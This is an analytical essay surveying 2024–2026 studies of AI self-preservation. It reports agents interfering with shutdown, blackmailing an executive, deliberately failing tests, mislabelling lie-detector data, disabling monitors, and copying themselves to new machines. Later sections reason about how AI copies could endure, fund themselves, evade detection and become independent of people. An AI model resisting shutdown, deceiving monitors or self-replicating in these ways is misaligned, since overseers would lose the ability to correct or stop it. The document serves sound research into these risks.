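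We can test the instrumental explanation more directly by changing whether breaking a rule would help. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to submit its analyses before the company shut down the virtual machine it was working on, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown. Other shortcuts, such as taking another team's budget, had nothing to do with survival.

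Agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Agents took the forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 runs when the approved method was blocked, compared with 4 of 210 when it worked. Even when the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it did nothing for the task. In most of the cases that a closer review confirmed, the agent had tried the approved method first. These results are fairly good evidence that agents sometimes break rules because doing so helps them finish the task, but only some of the rules in these tasks protected people's ability to shut the agent down.

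### When the agent's own fate changes

For twelve scenarios, *SurvAIval* includes variants that each weaken one pressure, so it can separate the effect of what happens to the agent from the effect of what happens to the task. The figures below are percentages of all runs, and most are approximate because they are calculated from rounded changes.

| What the scenario describes | Needed outcome blocked | Agent cites its own fate | Agent cites the task |
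|---|---|---|---|
| All eight pressures | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| Restriction in place of permanent deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| The work is covered without the agent | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| The person asks for each check in turn | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| The person puts people's safety first | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| A better successor is already available | 19% | 9% | 9% |

Restricting the agent instead of deleting it halved the share of runs in which it blocked the outcome. Cases in which the agent cited its own fate fell by about two thirds, while those citing the task were unchanged. Arranging for the work to get done reduced the cases citing the task but not those citing the agent's fate. So there seem to be at least two kinds of resistance, and a remedy for one may do little for the other. Across the whole benchmark, agents cited their own fate in 37 per cent of the cases of self-preservation, the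 task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent.

By the cost-benefit condition for resisting shutdown, a good successor should remove most of the reason to resist, but the drop in the successor row was small enough to be chance. Perhaps agents didn't assume that the successor would take over their current job. That was explicit in the row where the work is covered, and the drop there was clear.

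Two pairs of scenarios keep the agent's task the same and change only whether the result affects the agent. In the first pair, the agent labels transcripts as honest or deceptive, and the labels will be used to train a lie detector. Agents mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21 per cent of runs when the detector would monitor the agents themselves, compared with 7 per cent when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. In the second pair, the agent takes a short knowledge test. Agents gave wrong answers on purpose in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would get them replaced and their weights deleted, compared with 5 per cent when the score changed nothing.

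Two other comparisons show how easily an observer could mistake something else for self-preservation. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When agents had to choose which services would survive a cost cut, they bent the rules to save themselves in 51 per cent of runs, but to save an ordinary software tool in 64 per cent.

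The lie detector and the knowledge test are probably the best evidence so far that some agents respond specifically to their own fate. They still don't establish a drive to persist for its own sake. An agent could avoid replacement because it expects to do useful work later, or because it is continuing a story in which the machine wants to live. The effect was also limited, since agents did the job honestly in about three quarters of runs even when doing so would be to their disadvantage.

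Agents sometimes protect each other as well. Fortune (2026) describes experiments at the University of California in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying how people protect those they love, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. In *SurvAIval*, when agents resisted an order to shut down a related agent, they intervened directly in 70 per cent of cases. Agents could do all of this without caring about their own continuation, although an agent with an instrumental drive to persist would also have reason to protect a copy that shares its goals.

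### Judging one's own replacement

A model may deny that it wants to survive because its developers trained it to. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for inconsistency. They showed a model the test scores of two AI systems, one in service and a slightly better one that might replace it, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once as the system in service and once as the possible replacement. The scores were the same both times, so a model that based its answer only on them should have given the same answer.

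Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their answers in their own favour in more than 40 per cent of the 1,000 scenarios when their role changed between the system in service and the candidate to replace it. A model in service often invented switching costs that were not in the scenario, but dismissed such costs when it was the candidate. The reversals were most common when the new system was less than two points better, a margin at which a careful person might reasonably answer either way.

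Migliarini and colleagues also asked models for a verdict from a neutral position, to test whether they simply argue for whichever side they are on. The verdicts models gave as the candidate replacement mostly matched their neutral ones, but the most biased models often departed from their neutral verdicts when they were the system in service. The bias therefore lay mainly in resisting replacement, which a general habit of arguing for one's side wouldn't explain. Models could still have learned this pattern from human writing, since people also defend their jobs harder than they apply for new ones.

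The successor's identity affects the results. Describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old model reduced the reversals by about 9 percentage points in one version of Qwen3-30B and 16 in another. When real names and scores were used, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent. If this is a drive to persist, it seems to protect a lineage more than a single model, although loyalty to a company's products would produce the same pattern.

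Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in its own favour in only 3.5 per cent of the scenarios, the lowest rate recorded. But when the scenarios used real names, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that its safety training overcorrected. Accepting a worse replacement also shows poor judgement of the evidence, so a low reversal rate on this test doesn't necessarily mean good judgement.

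### Threats of deletion

In the experiment that attracted the most attention, Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models as email agents in a fictional company. As Chin describes it, the agent read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. When the researchers removed the less harmful options, most models resorted to blackmail, spying or something similar.

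In many versions the agent also had a goal that the company was abandoning, so an instrumental drive would explain the blackmail. It is harder to explain why some models blackmailed the executive when the only threat was replacement and, according to the emails, the new system had the same priorities. Some models doubted that the new system really shared their priorities, while others simply claimed that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion about the set-up. The transcripts don't seem to support a firmer conclusion.

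Later studies have produced conflicting results on how a threat of deletion affects agents. Mia Hopman and colleagues looked for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the agent's developers don't want. According to *SurvAIval*, they found that removing the threat of deletion nearly eliminated scheming for one model and one prompt. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no such effect. When they told agents they would be permanently terminated, the rate of forbidden shortcuts fell by half a percentage point.

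The two results may not conflict. Hopman and colleagues also found very little scheming in realistic conditions, and the threat mattered under a prompt changed to encourage scheming. In the other study, agents faced the threat only when the approved method was still available, and they then broke the rules in fewer than 2 per cent of runs. An agent that can complete its task by the approved method has little reason to break the rules, even under threat. None of the eight versions combined the threat with a blocked approved method, which would be a more informative test.

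The effect of the threat also varies by model. In *SurvAIval*, when restriction replaced deletion, the share of runs in which Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the outcome fell by 39 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's share hardly changed. A researcher who tested only one of these models would have judged the threat of deletion decisive or irrelevant, depending on which model they chose.

### Language models that need energy

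In most of these tests, the agent learns of the threat from a sentence in an email or a log. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, instead placed language-model agents on a grid where they lost energy at every step and died when it ran out. The agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Their instructions explained the rules but gave them no goal.

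The agents looked for energy and, when there was plenty, reproduced without being asked to. The experimenters then put two agents side by side with little energy and none to collect. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models did so in half, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from about six trials. Small differences between models therefore mean very little.

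In another test, the agent's task was to collect treasure. When the route was safe, nearly every model went for it every time. When the route crossed lethal poison, four of the eight models went in only a third of the time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that survival instincts can override a task. But the instructions warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent, so an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have turned back, because it could die before reaching it. The models that did go in got only about half as far, on average, as they did on the safe route.

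Adding one sentence that told the agents they were players in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a hint that the attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than game-playing. It could equally show that the model was working out what sort of story it was in. A starving animal wouldn't become peaceful because somebody called its situation a game. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, and the experiment is persuasive on that point. The agents plainly had an as-if drive. It is difficult to tell whether they had anything more, because most of the tests gave them no other goal that survival could serve or conflict with. In the treasure test, caring only about the treasure could also have kept them out of the poison.

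### Newer and older models

If a drive to persist comes with intelligence, newer and more capable models should show more of it. The maths experiment fit this prediction, since the three models that resisted most were also the most capable, but most later results don't.

In *SurvAIval*, some of the strongest models tested (Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) had the lowest rates of resistance. Among Google's models, the rate fell from 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. But Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted more than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Migliarini and colleagues found no clear relationship between their results and models' scores on a difficult science exam. GPT-5.1 reversed itself in its own favour in 20 per cent of scenarios, and its successor GPT-5.2 did so in 61 per cent. Letting a model reason for longer generally made it more consistent, and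 cut the reversal rate of the small model Qwen3-8B from 86 to 42 per cent. In the treasure test, the larger models kept to the task more often than the smaller ones.

Training seems to matter more than capability. Chin reports that Anthropic reduced Claude's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training it on examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI, and that more recent Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. This is good evidence that a sufficiently capable agent need not resist, and it fits Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domesticated animals. The improvement from training on stories also suggests that stories were part of the cause of the blackmail.

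It is less clear how far the improvement extends. Anthropic still found other worrying behaviour in its agents, such as secretly tampering with code and altering transcripts to influence later decisions. Developers know the famous tests and can train against them, so a model's score on an old test may be a poor guide to how it would act in a new situation. These rates also do not measure the harm a single failure could do. If a stronger model resists a tenth as often but is far more likely to succeed when it does, people may not be any safer.

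### Staged crises and stated reasons

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of behaviour and abilities that could lead to people losing control of AI. They assessed whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, covered the whole subject, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. They call the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, not that the behaviour is unlikely.

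The most common weakness was artificial settings, and no study did well on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues add that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous behaviour, because nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. They also searched only up to August 2025, so the review leaves out the experiments that first appeared in 2026, some of which are more realistic.

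A staged crisis can largely determine how an agent behaves. Chin describes tests from 2024 in which OpenAI's o1 model had a strongly worded goal and found messages saying that it would soon be replaced. It tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of runs. In a related test, it tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent of runs with the strong wording and in fewer than 1 per cent without it. The researchers presented these as tests of what the model could do, not of what it tends to do.

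Agents may also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that it was being evaluated. The model may behave worse when it thinks the consequences are real, but the runs in which it took the story seriously may also have differed in other ways.

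Agents may act to preserve themselves even when they suspect a test. In *SurvAIval*, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B wrote that the situation was probably a test in 95 and 98 per cent of the runs with saved reasoning, yet they still showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 per cent. Qwen kept returning to the goal in its instructions and often planned to hide what it was doing, which looks more like playing an assigned part than wanting to survive. Kimi mostly expressed concern for the users who depended on it.

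Using recordings of real work can make a test less obvious. When Biyani and colleagues asked two other models how likely their transcripts were to be evaluations, the sessions with real developers scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine everyday use, while the standard programming tasks scored about 0.95 or higher. The method misses anything an agent does before it is asked to stop, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would pass. It also tests only goals that the agent received in its instructions, so it wouldn't reveal how an agent would defend a goal that it had picked up in training.

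The reasons that agents give may not be their real ones, either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed self-preservation in 79 runs for which its written reasoning was available. The reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of these runs, but the agent told the person so in only 17 of those 35. Counts based on what agents tell people could therefore understate how often their own survival is the reason. The written reasoning may also be incomplete or misleading, but it did change with the stakes. The model mentioned its own survival in 4 per cent of runs when it faced restriction rather than deletion, and in 45 to 67 per cent of runs in the other conditions.

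## What a system needs, besides a drive, in order to last

An agent that avoids one shutdown has only gained time before the next threat, such as a failed disk or an unpaid bill. How long it lasts depends on how often something damages it and how quickly the damage is repaired. Trying hard to survive helps only if it makes damage less frequent or repair faster.

### Copies, repairs and shared threats

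Suppose three computers each hold a copy of an AI system, and each copy has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing in any year. If nobody replaces lost copies, each has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, of lasting ten years. The chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.65³, or 0.72.

If somebody replaces lost copies at the end of each year, the system disappears only when all three are lost in the same year. If each copy has a separate 10 per cent chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing all three is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and the system's chance of lasting ten years is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99. But the copies may share a threat, such as the failure of a common power supply. If this has a 2 per cent chance of destroying all of them in any year, the chance of lasting ten years falls to 0.98¹⁰ × 0.99, or about 0.81.

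| Arrangement | Chance that a copy is left after ten years |
|---|---|
| One copy, no repair | 0.35 |
| Three copies, no repair | 0.72 |
| Three copies, lost ones replaced every five years | 0.87 |
| Three copies, lost ones replaced every year | 0.99 |
| The same, with a shared threat of 2% a year | 0.81 |
| A hundred copies, replaced every year, with the same shared threat | 0.82 |

Repair matters even more over longer periods. Without the shared threat, three copies have a 0.90 chance of lasting a century if somebody replaces the lost ones every year, and less than one chance in 10,000 if nobody does. Extra copies hardly help against a threat they all share. Halving that threat from 2 to 1 per cent a year would raise three copies' chance of lasting ten years from 0.81 to 0.90, a much larger gain than adding 97 copies would bring.

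None of these figures depends on whether the copies want to survive. Suppose each of the three copies has a strong drive to persist, which halves its yearly risk to 5 per cent, but can't replace the others. The probability that at least one lasts ten years is then 0.94. For three inert files that a technician checks once a year, it is 0.99.

To last without anyone looking after it, an AI system would have to secure all of the following:

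- computing power to run on
- money, or something else to exchange for what it needs
- energy
- new hardware as the old hardware wears out
- protection from people or programs trying to remove it
- faithful copying of its goals, if the same agent is supposed to last

### Copying to new machines

Researchers have measured the first of these more than the others, by testing whether AI agents can set up copies on new computers. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has 20 groups of tasks covering four abilities: getting a model's weights, getting computing power or money, starting a copy on new machines, and keeping it there. In the first round, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on the hardest versions of 9 groups.

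That standard is less demanding than it sounds, because if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7 per cent of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An agent outside a test might not get ten tries, since a failed attempt could alert someone.

Scores have risen quickly. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that, averaged over 11 of the 20 groups, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. They were better at getting computing power and money than at starting copies or keeping access to the machines. The weaker skills matter more for endurance, since a copy that somebody removes the next day does little to help a system last.

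Success at separate steps is also a poor guide to success at all of them in a row. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at each of four steps would complete the sequence only 13 per cent of the time. Palisade Research tested whole sequences in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), in which agents had to break into another machine and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.5 obtained the model's weights in 32 of 43 attempts but got a copy working in only 6. The older Claude Opus 4 succeeded in about 6 per cent of attempts and GPT-5 in none. Palisade's summary of the study gives success rates of 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33 per cent for GPT-5.4, or 15 per cent if we count the attempts that GPT-5.4 refused.

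The Claude and GPT agents copied the publicly available weights of Qwen, a different model, not their own. Each new copy received the original agent's instructions, so whether the agent survived depends on whether we identify it with its weights or its instructions. The case is clearer for Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts.

In the newest results, from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process of self-replication in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If they kept improving at their past rate, these smaller models would catch up by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman note that copies spread across many small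 devices would be hard to shut down because they would have no central off switch.

Spreading out in this way removes one shared threat but leaves others. Every copy would still run on a machine that people had built, and would rely on people to power that machine and replace it when it broke. Better copying doesn't reduce that dependence, though it could make the copies very troublesome for as long as people kept the machines running.

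### Paying the bills

An agent that didn't steal computing power would have to buy it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent self-funding when its expected revenue covers its costs over some period. These costs come from running the model, using tools, renting servers, making transactions and repeating failed work. An agent can be very good at its job and still run out of money if customers don't want the work.

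*Can an AI agent pay for itself?* describes an agent that a developer in Poland set up in August 2026. The developer gave it a server and $21.50 in digital currency, and instructed it only to pay for itself. After a month it had earned $1.11, while the server cost about $10 a day. The developer says it fell short by a factor of about 125, but these figures imply a factor closer to 270.

The agent's work was quite good. It made 50 submissions for posted rewards, had none rejected and won first place twice, once against 128 people. But all of its income came from such rewards, and it never sold anything. The developer then looked for buyers in a registry where agents sell services to one another. The registry's 15,155 listings had total sales of about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift-card service accounted for 68 per cent of that, and the median listing earned two cents a month.

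*OpenLife* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a drive to persist is enough. Its six agents had no assigned task, and their designers organised each one around its own persistence. Every call to the language model reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. The agents responded by saving, waiting and changing strategy.

One of them, sami, earned about 2 per cent of what it spent, according to *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, which appears to be its own report. It tried five ways of earning money, and all of them failed within 40 days. One platform suspended its account without giving a reason, another rejected every bid it made, and a third had no work for it. *OpenLife* adds that an agent can't obtain an identity, a wallet or legal standing on its own, so people had to help. These agents had about as strong an as-if drive as a designer could give them, but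 sami lasted only because somebody else paid its expenses.

At least one agent reportedly did better. In *I gave my AI agent $50*, the owner asked an agent to earn $750, the price of a small computer, and says it succeeded. It made $3.55 on the first day by offering a guide to writing AI prompts, with optional payment. On the second day, the owner's post about the experiment got more than 200,000 views, and more people paid. The agent seems to have benefited a good deal from the novelty of an agent trying to buy a computer, which would wear off if many agents tried it. Raising money for one purchase is also easier than covering costs every month.

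These are a few small projects, mostly described by the people running them, and a more capable agent could do much better. But even a rich agent would be easy to stop if it depended on one host. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that whoever runs the server can shut the agent down regardless of its balance, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the same objection to projects that call an agent autonomous because it has a wallet. Money helps an agent last mainly when the agent can spend it on alternatives, such as a second host that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

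### Surviving without people

A system that buys power and hardware still depends on people to produce them. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a stricter milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. Such a population would have enough physical infrastructure to keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

At first, such a population would have to keep the power on and repair the buildings, chips and robots it already had. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. Later it would need substitutes for materials that ran short, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thought that today's AI clearly couldn't do this, but that a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

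The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed with the forecast in the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* He gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of coming true within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Much of Cotra and Lee's disagreement is about whether robots mainly lack good brains or good bodies. Cotra thinks the brains are the bigger problem, so better AI could make existing kinds of robots far more useful. Lee doubts that robots' hands are good enough, and worries even more about repair. A person can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory. He also remembers visiting a company whose delivery robots already worked well. Six years later, the company had grown a great deal, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

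Repair is important because the robots would have to replace one another. Suppose that making a new robot takes two weeks of robot labour, including a share of the mining, chipmaking and power generation behind it. If robots wear out after one week, 1,000 of them can make only 500 replacements, and after ten weeks about one robot is left. If they last four weeks, they can replace themselves using half of their working time and spend the rest keeping the data centres running. Their drive to survive might be equally strong in both cases.

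Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on this sort of work, and that very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. This is a good reply for chip factories, where a small improvement is worth a lot of money, but a weaker one for the thousands of less profitable jobs that the factories indirectly depend on, such as threading cables through crawl spaces. Cotra does expect general-purpose robots to do those jobs.

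Cotra also thinks AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny self-copying machines more like living cells. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), Cotra wrote in March 2026 that she had underestimated AI capabilities and that some of her January predictions were already starting to come true. Those predictions were about AI capabilities in general, so they support her view of AI's intelligence more than they answer Lee's worries about robot parts such as elbows.

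Cotra's most useful suggestion may be to track how many people the existing AI systems need. She guesses tens of millions. A fall to a few thousand would already matter, because an AI might then be able to persuade or coerce enough people to keep it going. Lee agrees that AI could direct willing human workers through earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks this would still take far more than a thousand people.

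*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists the requirements in more detail, as 21 technologies in five groups: maintaining and copying hardware, managing resources, sensing, learning, and communication and cooperation. The list includes spare parts, energy supply and self-diagnosis, as well as ethical rules for a society of AIs, since many systems would have to work together. Some entries, such as evolutionary computing, are particular methods that an AI might not need.

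Yamakawa estimated the difficulty of each technology by asking versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. In four of the five runs, the models rated the technologies harder to achieve with less human help, and he concluded that complete independence would probably take more than a century at the current level of technology. The fifth run reversed the order, with the technologies rated easiest for AI alone in space. That run used Gemini with much the same set-up as one of the other four, so the ratings seem too unstable to be much use for predicting dates, and Yamakawa warns against trusting them too much. The list is still a useful reminder that most of what an AI would need is neither intelligence nor motivation.

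### Keeping the same goals

A system's goals could gradually change even if it meets all of these physical needs. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could prevent this for an extremely long time. They think it will become possible to store complicated values digitally, correct errors in the copies and keep copies in many places. An institution run by such AI could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate, intelligent interference would change its goals.

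The error correction is the easiest part to defend. Suppose a file contains a trillion bits, each with a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about a million errors a year. With three copies, a computer can compare them every year and restore each bit to the majority value. An error then gets through only if the same bit flips in at least two copies, which would happen to about three bits a year. With five copies, an error would get through about once in 100,000 years, and with seven, about once in 30 billion years.

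This calculation is the same kind as the one for the three computers, and it has the same limits: the errors must be independent, and something must keep comparing the copies. If a software fault writes the same wrong value to every copy, the vote will return that value.

Preserving the file that stores an agent's goal doesn't guarantee that the goal will stay the same. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, it could learn about the world without altering them. But in a language model, the same weights produce both its knowledge and whatever goals it has, so freezing the weights also keeps them from storing new knowledge. An agent with frozen weights can still change by accumulating notes, and its surroundings can change too. A reservoir-monitoring agent might find that engineers have drained the reservoir and built two smaller ones nearby. Even a perfect copy of its original goal may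 not settle which one it should monitor.

Under Finnveden and colleagues' proposal, later versions of the AI could change while the original stayed in storage and was restored from time to time to judge whether they still served its aims. This would catch some kinds of drift, but the original would know much less than the systems it was judging. It might not understand their plans, and they might control what it saw. An institution could limit drift by going back to the original every month, but it would lose a month's learning each time, which could be fatal in a fast-changing world.

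Remmelt Ellen's doubts about machine ecosystems apply here too, because pieces of software that are each free of errors can still interact badly. So the argument seems strong for the survival of a record of the goals, but much weaker for the survival of an agent that still pursues them as it learns and acts. Error correction would also preserve any mistakes developers made in the original goals. And keeping the same goals may not help a system last, since the AGIs in Miller and colleagues' competition survived by giving up most of theirs.

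### When trying to last makes things worse

More copies protect a system from accidents, but they can also make it easier to find. Suppose again that each copy has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing in any year and that something replaces the lost ones. Each copy also has a 1 per cent yearly chance of alerting defenders, who then remove every copy.

| Number of copies | Chance of lasting ten years |
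|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | less than 0.0001 |

Two copies are best here, and an agent that made a hundred to be safe would almost certainly fail. Unconnected copies would do better, since finding one wouldn't reveal the rest, but they would also have more trouble replacing each other. Open resistance to shutdown can also backfire if owners get rid of the systems that resist.

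People can maintain a system that is useful to them, so it need not maintain itself. Users' attachment to GPT-4o brought it back from retirement, regardless of whether the model had a drive to persist. The self-funding agents struggled to find a single customer, while the language models they ran on had secure funding because they were already earning money for the companies that sold them by helping people with other things. This arrangement lasts only as long as people want what the system provides, but that may be longer than an agent could last alone.

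A system can last without doing anything. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A retired Claude model therefore has a good chance of lasting for years as a file, without running or persuading anyone to save it. All of those files could be lost if the company fails. A stored model also achieves nothing, but that is a loss only if it has goals beyond the continued existence of its weights.

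Activity can also use up what a system needs. Sami spent $30 a day, which *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* treats as the minimum cost of keeping it running. If Sami had run on only one day in ten, with no costs in between, the same money would have lasted more than two years. Thinking about how to avoid running out of money also uses up the budget, so it may make an agent run out sooner.

Agents can do similar damage to one another. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes five simulations, each run by a different model. Grok's agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days, while Claude's society was the safest. The crimes may not have caused the extinction, but the link was direct among Yoshida and Man's simulated agents, where an agent that kept all the food starved the partner its own run depended on.

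AI systems depend on people in much the same way. Cotra observes that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. If tens of millions of people keep today's systems going, an attack that left only the power stations without workers could be enough to shut those systems down. A far-sighted AI that wanted to last would therefore have a strong reason to protect people for as long as it needed them. Yamakawa suggests that people might delay self-sufficient AI to keep this bargaining power, but warns that an AI intent on surviving might resist the delay.
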